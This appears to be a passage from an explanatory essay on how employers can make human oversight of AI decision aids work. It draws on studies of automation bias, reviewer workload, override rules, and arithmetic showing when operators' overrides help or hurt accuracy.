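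An aid can also offer two answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests this on questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. People recruited online saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% |
| AI alone | 37.7% |
| People shown two answers | 38.3% |

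People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right. It also rose by 5.3 points on questions the AI had got wrong, but that increase could have been due to chance. About two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from people adopting correct answers. Offering a choice made the aid more useful but didn't clearly help people catch its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller parts and pass people the parts it was unsure of. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but had no effect on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers think the parts covered what a conversation was about and left out whether anyone was lying.

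*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants and found a similar pattern. Explanations often made an AI system more acceptable without making people's decisions more accurate, and some increased misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Putting more effort into checking made people less complacent. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish many experiments on interfaces, so it may have missed designs that work. Still, an employer should prefer a change that makes operators look at the evidence to one that just gives them more to read.

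### Time, workload and the power to say no

A better screen won't help an operator who has no time to use it. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that the harder it is to verify a machine's output, the more likely people are to trust it too much. The Straits Times column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Suppose two senior engineers each have two hours a day for reviews and must cover 40 changes between them. They have six minutes for each change, or three if AI doubles the number of changes.

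The firm could hire more reviewers, limit how many changes each reviewer handles, or require a full review only for risky changes. A limit is easy to enforce if the software stops assigning work to reviewers who reach it. Training reviewers to work faster might help a little, but could also teach them to skim.

Operators also need the authority to reject advice. If a nurse can accept an alert's recommendation with one click but needs a doctor's signature to reject it, she may follow advice that she knows is wrong. An examiner can detect this by planting errors in a test and asking her privately what she thinks of each recommendation. If she recognises eight of ten planted errors but overrides only four, her manager should make rejecting advice as easy as accepting it, instead of giving her more practice at finding errors. The manager should also support her when a reasonable override turns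 out to be wrong.

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, which is too short to show how people feel about the work once it is routine. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week. They found the work mostly tolerable and had enough control over how they did it. But they disliked the repetition, had little contact with the students or one another, and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything.

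The researchers changed the software for the last few weeks. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. Tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered, which was reasonable because the university used it to update the assistant only once. They also read the conversations afterwards, too late to stop a wrong answer from reaching the student.

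Faas and colleagues conclude that screen design can't make up for a job in which people never see the effect of their work. The study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show that boredom made them worse at catching mistakes. Five conversations a week is also a light load, and a nurse with hundreds of alerts might find the same work much less tolerable. An employer could still follow up every override and tell the operator whether she was right, which would give her a reason to keep checking.

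### When the aid is better than the operator

So far, the aim has been to help operators catch more errors. But if an aid is much more accurate than the people who check it, their overrides can do more harm than good.

Let a be the share of the aid's outputs that are right. Let k be the share of wrong outputs that the operator corrects, and r the share of right outputs that she replaces with a wrong answer. Her checking raises accuracy only if:

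k × (1 − a) > r × a

Suppose an operator corrects 60% of the aid's errors. If the aid is right 80% of the time, she does more good than harm as long as she wrongly overrides fewer than 15% of its right answers. That limit falls to about 3% if the aid is right 95% of the time, and to about 0.6% at 99%. An operator whose checks helped when the hospital bought the aid may therefore do more harm than good after a few updates make it more accurate, even if her own skill hasn't changed.

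Xu and colleagues found a large gap between the AI's accuracy and people's. On almost a thousand questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the most common answer from several people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which means the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28%. Anyone who overrode the AI at every disagreement would have changed about three right answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer she corrected.

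Choosing perfectly between the AI's answers and the people's would have raised accuracy to about 78%. When the researchers chose by confidence ratings, accuracy was 69.3%, hardly better than the AI alone. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. This is also a reason to doubt that a traffic light based on models' confidence would work as well in other settings as it seems to have in the physicians' trial.

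The participants were members of the public, and some questions came from very hard science exams, so the gap between people and the AI is weak evidence about radiologists reading scans. The gap was also much smaller on some tasks, and on one test of spotting deception, people beat the AI by one question out of 60.

Where such a gap does exist, it may be best to train operators to defer to the aid. A trainer would show them their own record of overrides, then teach them to follow the aid except in a short list of situations, such as when a blood test is missing.

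The employer could also stop having operators routinely check the aid's decisions. Staff would instead review samples of those decisions and watch for changes over weeks or months, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The autonomous test for diabetic eye disease mentioned earlier already works without a clinician's decision. Removing the routine check would also make it harder to blame operators for errors they had little chance of catching, because the employer would have to take responsibility for the aid.

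There are good reasons, however, to be cautious about removing human review of each case. Overall accuracy treats all errors as equal, although some do far more harm than others. An aid that outperforms people on average may also do badly after a new scanner arrives, when nobody is checking each case. Green points out that government decisions should respond to a person's circumstances, which a rule-bound algorithm may ignore. The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively.

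### Choosing between training, redesign and not deploying

An employer can use the same kinds of seeded errors to find out what is going wrong. It should first test its best operators with unlimited time and every record they ask for, then test them at working speed with the usual interruptions. Ordinary staff should also take the second test. All the tests need plenty of cases where the aid's advice is correct, to measure how often people wrongly override it.

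| What the tests show | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The best operators catch the errors at working speed, but others don't | Train the others | The Berlin experiments with planted errors, and the lessons on an AI's weak spots |
| The best operators catch the errors only with more time or information | Change the display, the workload or the rules for overriding | The physicians' trial and Three Mile Island |
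| Operators spoil more right advice than they correct wrong advice, and the aid is safe enough alone | Train them to defer, or replace the routine check with audits | Xu and colleagues |
| Even the best operators miss the errors, and the aid isn't safe enough alone | Don't deploy the aid | Green's argument, and the first Epic sepsis model |

The evidence for training comes from randomised experiments, but mostly with students and members of the public. The evidence for redesign comes from one preprint with physicians, some interface studies that were small or had mixed results, and accidents that had several causes. The case for deferring rests on arithmetic that holds for any aid, but an employer has to supply its own figures. None of these experiments directly compares a course with a design change.

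If training and redesign would both work, the employer should usually start with the redesign. A software change reaches all current operators at once and everyone who joins later, while a course has to be repeated as people leave or forget. After the redesign, the employer should repeat the tests, because a new display can give operators new habits, and then train people on the errors they still miss.

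A decision not to deploy an aid needn't be permanent. A hospital can keep running it silently and test each new version. Training nurses could not have made Epic's first sepsis model flag the cases it missed, but the company's second version was much better.
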